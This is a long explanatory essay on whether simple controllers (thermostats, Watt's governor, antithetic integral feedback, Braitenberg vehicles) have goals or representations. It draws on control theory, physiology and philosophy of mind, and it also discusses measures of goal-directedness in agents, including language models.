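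### Thresholds that people call set points

Mitchell and colleagues accept the separate loops but want to keep the term "set-point". They use it for the body temperature at which a particular response begins, so each response has its own set-point. They write the response as proportional to the difference between body temperature and that threshold, which is the same formula as the heater's 0.4(19 − T). They argue that a mammal never rests at its set-points, much as the room with the proportional thermostat never reaches 20 °C. A mammal is always producing heat, so at least one heat-losing response must always be running.

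Their illustration is a water tank with two valves, each worked by a float on a lever. Extra inflow raises the water until the outlet valve opens far enough to match it, and a leak lowers the water until the inlet valve does the same. The level stabilises each time at a different height. No part of the tank holds a target level, and it needs no reference signal. (The Watt governor, which regulated steam engines with spinning weights, is a similar case.)

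But the tank has something like a stored value, because changing the length of a lever changes the level at which the water settles. A bimetal thermostat's set point is also just the position of a piece of metal. So for a single device, the contrast between stored and unstored goals is less sharp than it appears in the dispute. The tank and the body both lack a single part whose adjustment would move the whole system's target.

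Much of the remaining disagreement is over words. Mitchell and colleagues collect dozens of published definitions of "set-point" and class most of them as faulty. One of these comes from Michel Cabanac, who defends the older concept. In *Adjustable set point* (2006), he describes the set point as an information input to the system, and as the value at which the regulated variable stabilises when nothing outside disturbs it. The two-device room has no such value, because if it exchanged no heat with the outdoors, it would stay at whatever temperature between 19 and 22 it already had.

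Recent reviews mostly favour several control loops, though they differ on how much the brain centralises control. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, accepts thresholds as set points for individual responses but describes the body's overall temperature as an emergent balance point. Mo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Metabolic Signal Linking Neural and Endocrine Circuits*, still call the preoptic area a functional "comparator", but acknowledge that its neurons' activation thresholds are poorly defined. In medical writing, the case report *Recurrent Hypothermia and Autonomic Dysfunction Secondary to Shapiro Syndrome* still attributes temperature control to a hypothalamic "thermostat", while *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* calls that concept unhelpful.

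Experiments on fruit-fly larvae suggest that a set point can have a definite location without being a stored number. *Gain Control of Peripheral Input by Core Brain Thermosensors Drives Drosophila Thermoregulation* (Lazopulo, Zlatic and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain warmth-sensitive neurons in the brain set the larva's preferred temperature. Above that temperature, these neurons make the larva turn when it gets warmer by changing the weight given to signals from sensors elsewhere in the body.

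### A target made of two rates

*Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* (Feketa, Birkoben and colleagues, 2023) describes a temperature regulator whose target the engineers could not state before they switched it on. They attached two electronic oscillators to a small plate. As the plate warms, one oscillator produces pulses faster and the other more slowly. One oscillator's pulses charge a capacitor and the other's discharge it, and the capacitor's voltage drives an element that can heat or cool the plate. The target is the temperature at which charging and discharging cancel.

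The plate stayed below 30 °C even when a lamp heated its surroundings to over 40 °C. The engineers then changed how strongly the oscillators inhibited each other, which moved the target from 29 to 27 °C. They had to find it by trial because no component stored a target temperature.

Living cells can use a tidier version, called antithetic integral feedback, which Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016) proposed in *Antithetic Integral Feedback Ensures Robust Perfect Adaptation in Noisy Biomolecular Networks*. The aim is to control the amount of some protein, X. The cell makes a molecule Z₁ at a constant rate μ, and Z₁ promotes the production of X. The cell makes a second molecule, Z₂, at a rate θ for each unit of X. When a Z₁ meets a Z₂, they bind and put each other out of action, one for one. This gives two equations:

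change in Z₁ = μ − rate of annihilation

change in Z₂ = θX − rate of annihilation

Subtracting the second from the first removes the annihilation:

change in (Z₁ − Z₂) = μ − θX

At rest nothing changes, so μ = θX and X = μ/θ. If the cell makes μ = 10 units of Z₁ a minute and θ = 0.5 units of Z₂ a minute for each unit of X, X settles at 20. Z₁ − Z₂ is the equivalent of the running total in integral action.

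Suppose that each unit of Z₁ causes the cell to make one unit of X a minute, and that the cell destroys X at a rate of 100% a minute. Z₁ must then settle at 20 to keep X at 20. If the rate of destruction doubles, X falls at first. The cell therefore makes less Z₂, more Z₁ survives, and Z₁ builds up to 40, which brings X back to 20. X settles at 20 regardless of how fast it breaks down or how readily the two molecules bind, provided that the system settles at all.

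Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) built such a loop in the bacterium *E. coli* and described it in *A Universal Biomolecular Integral Feedback Controller for Robust Perfect Adaptation*. Their Z₁ was a protein that switches genes on, and their Z₂ was a molecule that binds and disables it. To disturb the loop, they had the cells make an enzyme that destroyed the controlled protein. With the feedback connected, the protein's level fell much less than in cells where they had broken the loop. They also used the design to steady the bacteria's growth rate against a change in temperature.

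Growing cells don't follow the equations exactly, because growth dilutes both molecules. If dilution removes a fraction δ of each per minute, X settles at (μ − δ(Z₁ − Z₂))/θ. In the example, Z₁ is well above Z₂, so X would settle somewhat below 20, and the shortfall would again depend on the disturbance.

No molecule in this loop represents 20. The target is a relation between two rates, and changing either rate moves it. Still, the objection that μ is a reference signal, with θX as the sensor reading and the annihilation as the subtraction, seems largely right. In an ordinary thermostat, too, the temperature at which the reading matches the set point depends on how the sensor is calibrated. So although the antithetic loop has nothing resembling a dial, it is closer to a thermostat than the two-device room is.

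### Crossed wires

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines that don't even have a threshold. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. The brighter the light on a sensor, the faster the motor connected to it turns.

If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left and drives at the lamp, accelerating as it gets closer. Braitenberg playfully described the uncrossed vehicle as a coward and the crossed one as aggressive. If light slows the motors instead, the uncrossed vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest near it.

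The crossed vehicle stops turning when its two sensors receive equal light, which happens when it faces the lamp. But no part of it records where the lamp is, or that it heads for lamps. It would also drive into a mirror that reflected a lamp, and if its light sensors were replaced with heat sensors, it would drive into a stove. An engineer who took it apart would find only a pair of crossed wires, which steer it to a lamp only if there is one in the room.

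### Is it only a marble in a bowl?

The objection to the idea that a system can have a goal stored nowhere is that such a system is no more goal-directed than Bedau's marble in its bowl. On this view, the system has only an equilibrium, which people have chosen to call a goal.

The room's arithmetic strengthens the objection. On the cold day, the drift and the heater together change the temperature by 0.5(17.2 − T) a step. The temperature of an unheated shed with very leaky walls would follow exactly the same course if the air outside were 17.2 °C. The drift alone, 0.1(outside − T), also has the same form as a thermostat's 0.4(20 − T). If that form were enough for a goal, every shed would have the goal of matching the outside temperature.

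However, this argument also applies to a thermostat with a stored set point. The temperature in the original heated room changes by 0.5(18 − T) each step, so that room also behaves like a shed in mild air. Anyone who thinks that the thermostat has a goal and the shed does not must find a difference outside the equation, and the two-device room may also differ from the shed in that way.

Requiring a system to cancel a steady push is too strict a test for having a goal. The test accepts a controller with integral action, which eventually cancels a constant disturbance, and excludes a marble in a bowl, which a constant wind holds away from the bottom. But it also excludes the proportional thermostat and, if Mitchell and colleagues are right, the human body.

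A better test is whether the response is separate from the thing it corrects. In a controller it is, so someone can unhook the float from its valve, or cross the vehicle's wires, and the same parts will then ignore the disturbance or make it worse. The marble has no such connection to change, because the slope it has climbed is also what pushes it back. This test separates the heater, the tank, the bacterial loop and the vehicles from the marble and the shed, whether or not anything stores a target. Passing it shows that a system regulates something, but not which value, if any, is its goal.

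Mitchell and colleagues hold that the body's responses share the goal of thermal equilibrium, where the body neither gains nor loses heat, and that no particular temperature is the target. They repeat a physiologist's remark that one can keep a bank account in balance by watching what goes in and out, without knowing how much is in it. That is true, but the account could stay balanced at almost nothing, and a corpse in a cool room also reaches thermal equilibrium. A living body's responses keep it within a survivable range because they start at particular temperatures, so the goal has to include those thresholds as well as the balance.

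On that view, 37 °C is the temperature at which the body settles, given its thresholds, the strength of its responses and its surroundings, roughly as the room settles at 17.2 °C on a cold day. There would be more reason to call 37 °C a goal if evolution had favoured those thresholds because they lead to it. Similarly, a householder might choose a heater with a limit of 19 °C because it keeps the room at 17.2 °C in a typical winter.

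Nobody has shown this for the body. Mitchell and colleagues say that the advantage of a core temperature near 37 °C is unknown. Marino calculates that, with surroundings at 25 °C, warming a core at 36.6 °C by one degree raises heat production and the temperature gap that drives heat loss by the same proportion, about 8.6%. But the formula adds 11.6 degrees to whatever surrounding temperature one assumes, so at 20 °C it would give a core temperature of 31.6 °C. Marino presents the calculation only as an argument for plausibility.

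## Can an observer read the goal off the behaviour?

Imagine an observer who cannot open the thermostat but can watch the heated room for as long as they like. From the temperatures and the heater's output, they can work out the control law exactly. It is u = 8 − 0.4T. Neither 20 nor 18 appears in this formula, but a little rearranging produces either of them:

8 − 0.4T = 0.4(20 − T)

8 − 0.4T = 0.4(18 − T) + 0.8

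The top line describes a device that aims at 20 °C and falls short. The bottom line describes one that aims at 18 °C and reaches it because it always adds 0.8 degrees a step, which is what a room at 18 °C loses when it is 10 °C outside. The same law can be written with any other target if the constant changes to match, for example as 0.4(25 − T) − 2.

To tell the two devices apart, someone has to alter a part of the controller. A change in the weather doesn't distinguish them, because the two formulas give the same output at every temperature. Turning the dial doesn't either, because lowering either target by one degree reduces the output by 0.4. But if someone doubles the number that multiplies the error, the first device's output becomes 0.8(20 − T) and the room settles at about 18.9, while the second's becomes 0.8(18 − T) + 0.8 and the room stays at 18. A circuit that computed 8 − 0.4T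 directly would have no such part to alter, and then it is hard to see what would make one description more correct than the other.

### Working backwards from the law

Engineers can look for a goal more systematically using inverse optimal control. Ordinary optimal control starts with a description of the plant and a cost, a number that adds up everything the engineers want less of, and looks for the control law that minimises that cost. Inverse optimal control starts with the law and looks for the cost. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, introduces the ordinary problem with a room that has to get from 10 °C to 20 °C as fast as possible, then asks which costs a given feedback law minimises.

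Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already solved some simple cases, but the best-known result is Rudolf Kalman's, from 1964. Kalman considered linear plants with one input, and costs that add the weighted squares of the deviations to the weighted square of the control effort. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at the actuator, feeds in a signal of some frequency and subtracts what comes back round the loop. The result, as a multiple of the signal, is the return difference. Kalman showed that, under mild technical conditions, a stabilising law minimises some cost of this kind exactly when the size of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency:

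|1 + K(iω − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1

Here A describes how the plant changes by itself, B describes how the input affects it, K is the controller's gain and ω is the frequency. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by the return difference, so an optimal law of this kind never makes that effect larger than it would be without control. The condition follows from a formula that students derive in *Exercise 6 LQG and H∞*. With one input, the squared return difference in this formula equals 1 plus a term that cannot be negative.

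A heater that responds continuously and in proportion to the error always passes, but one wired to burn less as the room gets colder fails, even if the walls leak so much heat that the temperature stays stable.

Kalman's condition is for continuous time, and for a room that moves in steps it is somewhat looser. The room is simple enough to work out directly. Let x be the temperature minus 18, and v the heating minus 0.8. With 10 °C outside, the room becomes:

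next x = 0.9x + v

v = −0.4x

The room keeps 0.9 of its deviation at each step and the controller removes 0.4, so half is left. Now suppose that the law minimises the sum of qx² + v² over all future steps, where q is the weight on squared error and the weight on squared effort is 1. With a gain of k instead of 0.4, the deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − k at each step, and the sum from a starting deviation x₀ is:

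total cost = x₀² × (q + k²) / (1 − (0.9 − k)²)

This is smallest at k = 0.4 if q = 0.44. For a room that starts at 10 °C, eight degrees below its resting temperature, the costs are as follows.

| Gain | Cost of error | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.0 | 9.0 | 53.0 |
| 0.4 | 37.5 | 13.7 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 52.6 |

The thermostat behaves as if its goal were to keep the temperature near 18 degrees and the heating near 0.8 degrees, with squared temperature errors counting 0.44 times as much as squared deviations in heating. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so weights of 0.88 and 2 would produce the same control law.

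The result also depends on what the observer counts as effort. If effort is measured from 0.8, the heating needed to hold the room at 18 °C doesn't count. If all heating counts, the same law is optimal for an ideal temperature of about 18.2 °C, and the room stops at 18 °C because getting 0.2 °C closer to the ideal doesn't justify the extra heating. This makes 18.2 °C a third candidate for the target, alongside 18 °C and the 20 °C set on the dial.

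Some control laws don't minimise any cost of this form. With a gain of 1.2, for example, the room still settles, but it overshoots at every step, so a deviation of 1 degree becomes −0.3. A gain of 0.6 would leave a deviation of the same size, +0.3, with half the effort, so a gain of 1.2 is not optimal for any choice of weights. The claim that the thermostat is optimal therefore has some content, because it could have been false.

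Inferring a goal from behaviour becomes uninformative if the observer allows a wider range of costs. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that every stabilising linear law is optimal for infinitely many quadratic costs, once the cost can include a term that multiplies the deviation by the effort. One of their proofs starts from the cost (v + kx)², which is zero whenever the controller follows its law. Treating this cost as the controller's goal only says that the controller aims to do what it does. The result is still useful to engineers who want to build an optimising controller that copies a trusted simple one.

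### A different goal for each assumed room

The weight of 0.44 depends on the room keeping 0.9 of its deviation at each step. If the observer wrongly believes the room is perfectly insulated and keeps all of its deviation, the same calculation gives a weight of about 0.27, even though the thermostat is unchanged and its gain is still 0.4.

An observer who knows the goal can also use the behaviour to infer the designer's assumptions. For example, if the observer knows that the weight is 0.44 and that the law is optimal, they can work out that the designer assumed a room that keeps 0.9 of its deviation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a medical example in which a hidden condition determines which of two treatments works, and an agent that wants to cure the patient chooses between them. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes where the agent switches treatments. Suppose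 each treatment is useless in the wrong condition, and the agent switches to the first when the probability that it is the right one passes 25%. The two treatments must seem equally good to the agent at that point, so it must believe that the first, in the condition it suits, is three times as effective as the second is in the other condition.

Behaviour therefore shows only which goals are consistent with which models of the world, so an observer must know one to infer the other. People have the same difficulty with each other. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may think it won't rain.

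Even an observer who knows the plant can't always work out the weights from the control law. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) shows that, when the weight on effort is fixed and there are no cross terms, the law determines the remaining weights if the plant has as many inputs as state variables, but not if it has fewer inputs. The heated room has one of each. A more realistic room, in which the walls store heat and have their own temperature, has two state variables and one heater, so different sets of weights lead to the same law. Any of these sets is good enough for predicting what the controller will do in that room.

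The candidate goals lead to different predictions when the room changes. Suppose a builder insulates the room until it keeps all of its deviation. An observer who had settled on 0.44, and who expects the controller to remain optimal, predicts that its gain will rise to 0.48. An observer who had settled on 0.27 believed that the room already kept all of its deviation, and so predicts that the gain will stay at 0.40. It does, but only because this thermostat has the same gain in every room.

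AI researchers met the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a reward function from an agent's choices. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can place it in environments the observer designs. But this requires strong assumptions, including that the agent can see everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and adapts perfectly to each new environment. A thermostat doesn't meet the last assumption, because it doesn't adapt perfectly when the building is altered.

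### Pushing on the room

Powers, who located goals in reference signals, had a more practical method, called the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which quantity the system controls, predicts how a disturbance would change that quantity if nothing resisted, then applies the disturbance and compares the actual change with the prediction.

If the outside temperature falls from 10 °C to 0 °C and the heater's output stays at 0.8, the room ends up 10 degrees colder. With the proportional thermostat working, the room cools only from 18 °C to 16 °C, so something has cancelled 80% of the disturbance. The observer then looks for the cause and finds that the heater's output has risen from 0.8 to 1.6. Finally, the observer stops the system from sensing the room's temperature, for example by holding the sensor at a constant temperature, and checks that the resistance to the disturbance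 disappears. This last step excludes a marble in a bowl, which resists a push without sensing anything.

In his experiments with the lever and the moving mark, Powers compared how much the mark moved with how much it would move if the lever and the disturbance were unrelated. Suppose that the computer's disturbance alone would move the mark with a standard deviation of 30 mm, and that the lever movements alone would do the same. If the two were unrelated, their variances would add, and the mark's standard deviation would be about 42 mm. If it is actually 3 mm, the mark is about 14 times steadier than expected by chance. The correlation between lever and disturbance must then be about −0.995, even though the volunteer sees only the mark, not the disturbance.

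Marken used this test for a kind of mind-reading. Several shapes drift about a screen, each pushed by its own disturbance, and a volunteer's hand movements affect them all equally. The volunteer silently picks one and steers it. An observer can't easily tell which one, because all the shapes are moving, but a computer can identify it as the shape whose position is least related to its own disturbance. The volunteer can confirm the answer, so the test finds something real that watching alone would miss.

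The test is also good at correcting a wrong guess about which quantity a system controls. In the house where the ovens warmed the thermostat, it would show that the system controls the temperature of one patch of wall, not that of the study. But the test can't separate quantities that always change together. The temperature beside the sensor, the bend of the coil and the position of the electrical contact all pass, and an observer who wants to know which one the system controls has to interfere with the links between them.

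The test also doesn't identify the target without a further assumption. On Powers's theory, error drives the output, so the reference should be the value at which the output falls to zero. An observer could find that value by warming the room with an electric fire until the heater stopped, which would happen at 20 °C. But this result favours 20 over 18 only if no output means no error, and that assumption is false under the second way of writing the law.

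With integral action, the same assumption gives the wrong answer. When the room is at rest at 20 °C, the running total supplies 1.0 degree of heating per step, so a sudden gust of warm air would have to raise the reading to 22.5 °C before the heater stopped, even though the stored value is 20 °C. Here the observer should use the temperature at which the room settles. An observer therefore needs to know the type of controller before they can infer its target from its behaviour.

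### Beliefs for a thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued in 1979 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and it has no other beliefs, not even that it is a thermostat. McCarthy admitted that we can understand how thermostats work without ascribing beliefs to them. He used the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show what ascribing a belief involves, though the practice is most useful with systems whose structure we don't fully know, such as a large computer program or another person.

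The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the only test of whether a system has beliefs and desires is whether treating it as a rational agent that has them reliably predicts what it does. He called this method the intentional stance and distinguished it from predicting a system from its physics or its design. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and the supposed desire doesn't. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the stance works.

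Dennett recognised that the mechanism in a thermostat could, with a different sensor and actuator, regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its belief one about heat. He then imagined giving the device more abilities, such as seeing people shiver, ordering more fuel and taking into account that it is in Winnipeg in December. As these were added, fewer and fewer interpretations would fit. This is plausible, but it implies that an ordinary thermostat has many equally good interpretations.

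Scott Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, from a 2011 LessWrong essay, is the best-known case against reading goals into such machines. The robot wanders about, sweeping its camera from side to side, and fires a laser wherever part of the image contains enough blue. Anyone watching would say that it is trying to rid the world of blue things. But if someone puts a colour-inverting lens on the camera, the robot shoots at yellow objects, ignores blue ones and doesn't try to remove the lens. It also fires uselessly at a projected blue hologram. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything and is only running its program.

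The lens is weaker evidence against the robot's having a goal than it seems. A candle beside a thermostat's sensor causes the same kind of error, and on Powers's view this shows only that the thermostat's goal was always about the sensor's reading. Similarly, the robot still removes blue from its camera image with the lens on. Having a program doesn't rule out having a goal either, since people's brains also work by some mechanism.

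The robot's response to the hologram is harder to reconcile with a goal of removing blue. A person who wanted a room without blue in it would look for the projector after a few shots, but the robot has only one method and cannot detect that it has failed. The goal description predicts the robot's behaviour well in the conditions its designers expected and badly elsewhere. The same is true of a thermostat whose furnace someone has replaced with an air conditioner. Dennett could accept this and say that these are the situations in which to drop the intentional stance and look at the design. Someone who thinks a goal has to be more than a convenient summary would take these failures as a reason to say that neither machine had one.

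### Comparing the two descriptions

Since Dennett's test is about prediction, it should be possible to score descriptions of a system by how well they predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system as a device if they specify its output for each input, and as an agent if they specify what it optimises. They start with equal odds on the two kinds of description and use Bayes' rule to update the odds as they watch the system move.

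The test used a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move using a fixed rule based on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules. Described as an agent, it headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. The numbers below measure how surprising the path was under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

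| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference for the magenta balloon amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The wall-follower is a useful contrast because someone might say that it wants to avoid walls, but the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts it far better than any of the four goals. (Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four, which makes the contest a little unfair.)

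Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the heated room, that comparison makes the goal look simpler than it is. The law needs two numbers, 8 and 0.4, and the goal also needs two, a target and a weight. But the goal yields no command until someone adds how fast the room loses heat and how cold it is outside. In the grid, the agent descriptions use the map, but it isn't counted in their length. The case for a goal is stronger in their other example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than a list of all its weights.

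Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice tries to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters change this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start trying to go left if it is an agent.

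By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The controller in the insulated room is not an agent either, because one that was really minimising the cost with weight 0.44 would have moved its gain to 0.48. A thermostat that measured how quickly the house lost heat and adjusted its own gain would pass this part of the test without its designers. This seems a better criterion for agency than complexity, because an experimenter can check it. However, it makes agency depend on where one draws the boundary of the system, and a large enough boundary around almost any useful object will include somebody who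 would have made it differently.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead of a yes or no. Take a mouse that has cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. Someone who gives each direction a probability of 0.5 gets an average log-probability of −0.69 when predicting its moves. Someone who assumes that the mouse likes cheese but makes mistakes can get −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

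An on-off thermostat that always heated a cold room and never a warm one would also get 0.69, if the room were cold half the time. A thermostat wired backwards would get the same score, because the measure scores reliably achieving the opposite of a goal as highly as achieving the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign if the distinction matters. A more serious limitation is that the score depends on which variables the observer considers. Any system with a fixed rule is maximally directed towards its own actions, as with the cost (v + kx)², so MacDermott and colleagues measure goals in terms of outcomes rather than actions. But a strongly goal-directed system can still get a low score if the observer doesn't think of the right outcome.

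Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective, mainly because a goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, some protein, or not to be hungry, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats goals and beliefs as a perspective that an observer may choose to take, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose which states of the world count as good.

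That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. An observer can choose to describe the heated room in terms of 20 or 18, but can be wrong about whether the heater's output rises when the room cools, or whether the gain changes when the builder insulates the walls. These facts rule out many goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take this middle position. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and use its past behaviour to derive bounds, rather than a single prediction, on how it could behave in an environment where nobody has yet observed it.

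Some recent attempts to grade AI systems mix criteria about behaviour with criteria about internal structure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale for purpose whose lowest level is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." A thermostat is hard to place on this scale because its behaviour is purely reactive, but it stores a setting that at least looks like a representation of a goal.

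Arghal and colleagues examined both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This behaviour doesn't show whether the model had acquired a goal of collecting keys or had a mistaken belief that it would need one, which is the umbrella problem again. In separate tests on grids without keys, the researchers trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map even where the map was wrong.

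## Does any part of the loop represent the goal or the world?

Anyone can inspect every part of a simple controller, without the probes researchers need to find representations inside a language model. Even so, philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether the swinging arms on James Watt's steam-engine governor represent anything. Some hold that the arms represent the engine's speed. Others hold that nothing in the governor represents anything, and that much of what a brain does may also work without representations.

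### The governor

In the late eighteenth century, steam engines drove looms and spinning machines that needed to run at a steady speed. An engine slowed when a worker connected another loom, and sped up when the pressure in the boiler rose. A person working the steam valve by hand probably couldn't have corrected the speed quickly enough, so Watt adapted a device from windmills to do it.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (Wheeler 1993) describes how the centrifugal governor works. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel, so its speed follows the engine's. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end, and the faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the arms rise, the valve closes a little, less steam reaches the engine, and the engine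 slows down. When the arms sink, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

The arms obey the equation for a rotating pendulum:

acceleration of θ = s² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

Here θ is the arms' angle from the vertical, s is the speed of the spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinges. The spinning throws the balls outwards, gravity pulls them back, and friction stops them from swinging for ever. Once the arms have come to rest, the acceleration and the friction are both zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l × s²) for any arms that have lifted off the vertical. Arms 40 cm long would rest at these angles:

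| Spindle speed (turns a minute) | Arm angle |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0° |
| 54 | 40° |
| 60 | 52° |
| 66 | 59° |

Below about 47 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down whatever the speed.

The engine doesn't always return to the same speed, though most accounts of the governor suggest it does. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that an engine driving more looms needs more steam, which requires a wider valve, lower arms and therefore a slower engine. If the speed stayed the same, the arms would stay at the same height and the valve couldn't let in the extra steam. The heated room settles at 18 °C instead of 20 °C for the same reason.

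Weinberger also looked for the governor's goal. The textbook equations include a symbol for the "desired" speed, but it only stands for whatever speed the engine settles at, and no part of the governor corresponds to it. Weinberger contrasts this with integral control, which must track its distance from a set point and so must somehow contain the set point. The contrast doesn't hold for every proportional controller, because the one in the heated room subtracts its reading from a stored 20. But it seems right about the governor, which is therefore a poor place to look for a representation of a goal. Its arms are a better candidate for a representation of the world.

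### A governor that calculates

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure has to change and how far to turn the valve, turns the valve, and starts again. Wheeler, working from an earlier version of the argument, lists the parts this governor would need: instruments for speed and pressure, devices to calculate the error and the adjustment, something to turn the valve, and an executive to run everything in the right order.

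These parts would pass numbers to one another, each standing for a speed, a pressure or a valve setting. Van Gelder thought that representing, calculating, working through a cycle of steps and dividing a job among specialised parts usually go together, and that Watt's governor has none of these features. It doesn't measure first and then calculate, because the flywheel, the arms and the valve all move at once.

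One reply is that the governor is equivalent to a look-up table with a valve setting for each speed. Wheeler answers that a device with a table has to measure, look up and act in separate steps, which the governor doesn't do.

The thermostat in the heated room could be either kind of device. A chip that reads the temperature once a minute, subtracts it from 20 and multiplies by 0.4 is a small version of the governor that calculates. A metal coil that gradually opened a gas valve as the room cooled could follow nearly the same law without any steps. On van Gelder's view only the chip would represent the temperature, but nobody living in the house could tell which one they had, so watching the room won't settle whether its thermostat represents anything. Van Gelder would accept this, since one of the lessons he drew from the governor was that very different systems can do the same job.

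### Does the arm angle stand in for the speed?

Van Gelder gave four reasons not to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, though he admitted that it is tempting to do so. One is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Another is that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't be enough to make one represent the other. A third is that the two aren't properly correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing, which is when the governor matters most. When the arms are steady at 52°, the spindle is turning 60 times a minute. But it might be doing 63 if the arms pass through 52° on their way up, or 57 on their way down, depending on the friction and on how quickly the arms are moving.

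The deepest reason, in van Gelder's view, is that at every moment the engine's speed determines how the arms will move, and the angle of the arms determines how the speed will change. Mathematicians call such systems coupled. Van Gelder thought that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe this coupling.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel replied that the arm angle does stand in for the speed, because of how the valve uses it. On this account, a representation involves what is represented, the representation itself, and a user. The valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could move the valve. Explanations of the governor may not contain the word "representation", but Bechtel thinks that anyone explaining it to a puzzled person would begin by pointing out that the arms register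 the speed.

Appealing to the user of a representation also helps address the arms' lag behind the speed. Bechtel borrows an argument from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state can represent something even if it rarely or never corresponds to it. Suppose engineers build an alarm for radiation leaks, and it gives only false alarms because there is never a leak. Its alarms are still about radiation leaks because detecting them is the alarm's function. If Millikan is right, arms that lag slightly behind the speed can still represent it, somewhat inaccurately.

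On coupling, Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something that it also affects, and this seems correct. When a driver sees the speedometer at 80 and eases off the accelerator, the needle has affected the car's speed, but we still say it represents that speed. However, the speedometer has a driver to read it, while the governor has only a linkage and a valve.

### What does calling it a representation add?

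Anthony Chemero accepted much of this but questioned whether it helps explain the governor. *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000) separates the claim that such systems contain no representations from a claim about how scientists should explain them, and gives reasons to think the first is false. By Chemero's definition, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that suit each other. Its function is to fit the consumer's behaviour to some condition, even when that condition doesn't hold, and related states do the same for related conditions. The governor's arms seem to qualify. If somebody held them up by hand, the valve would close as though the engine were racing, and lower arm positions correspond to lower speeds. But the equations already predict everything the governor does, so it isn't clear what more the representation would explain.

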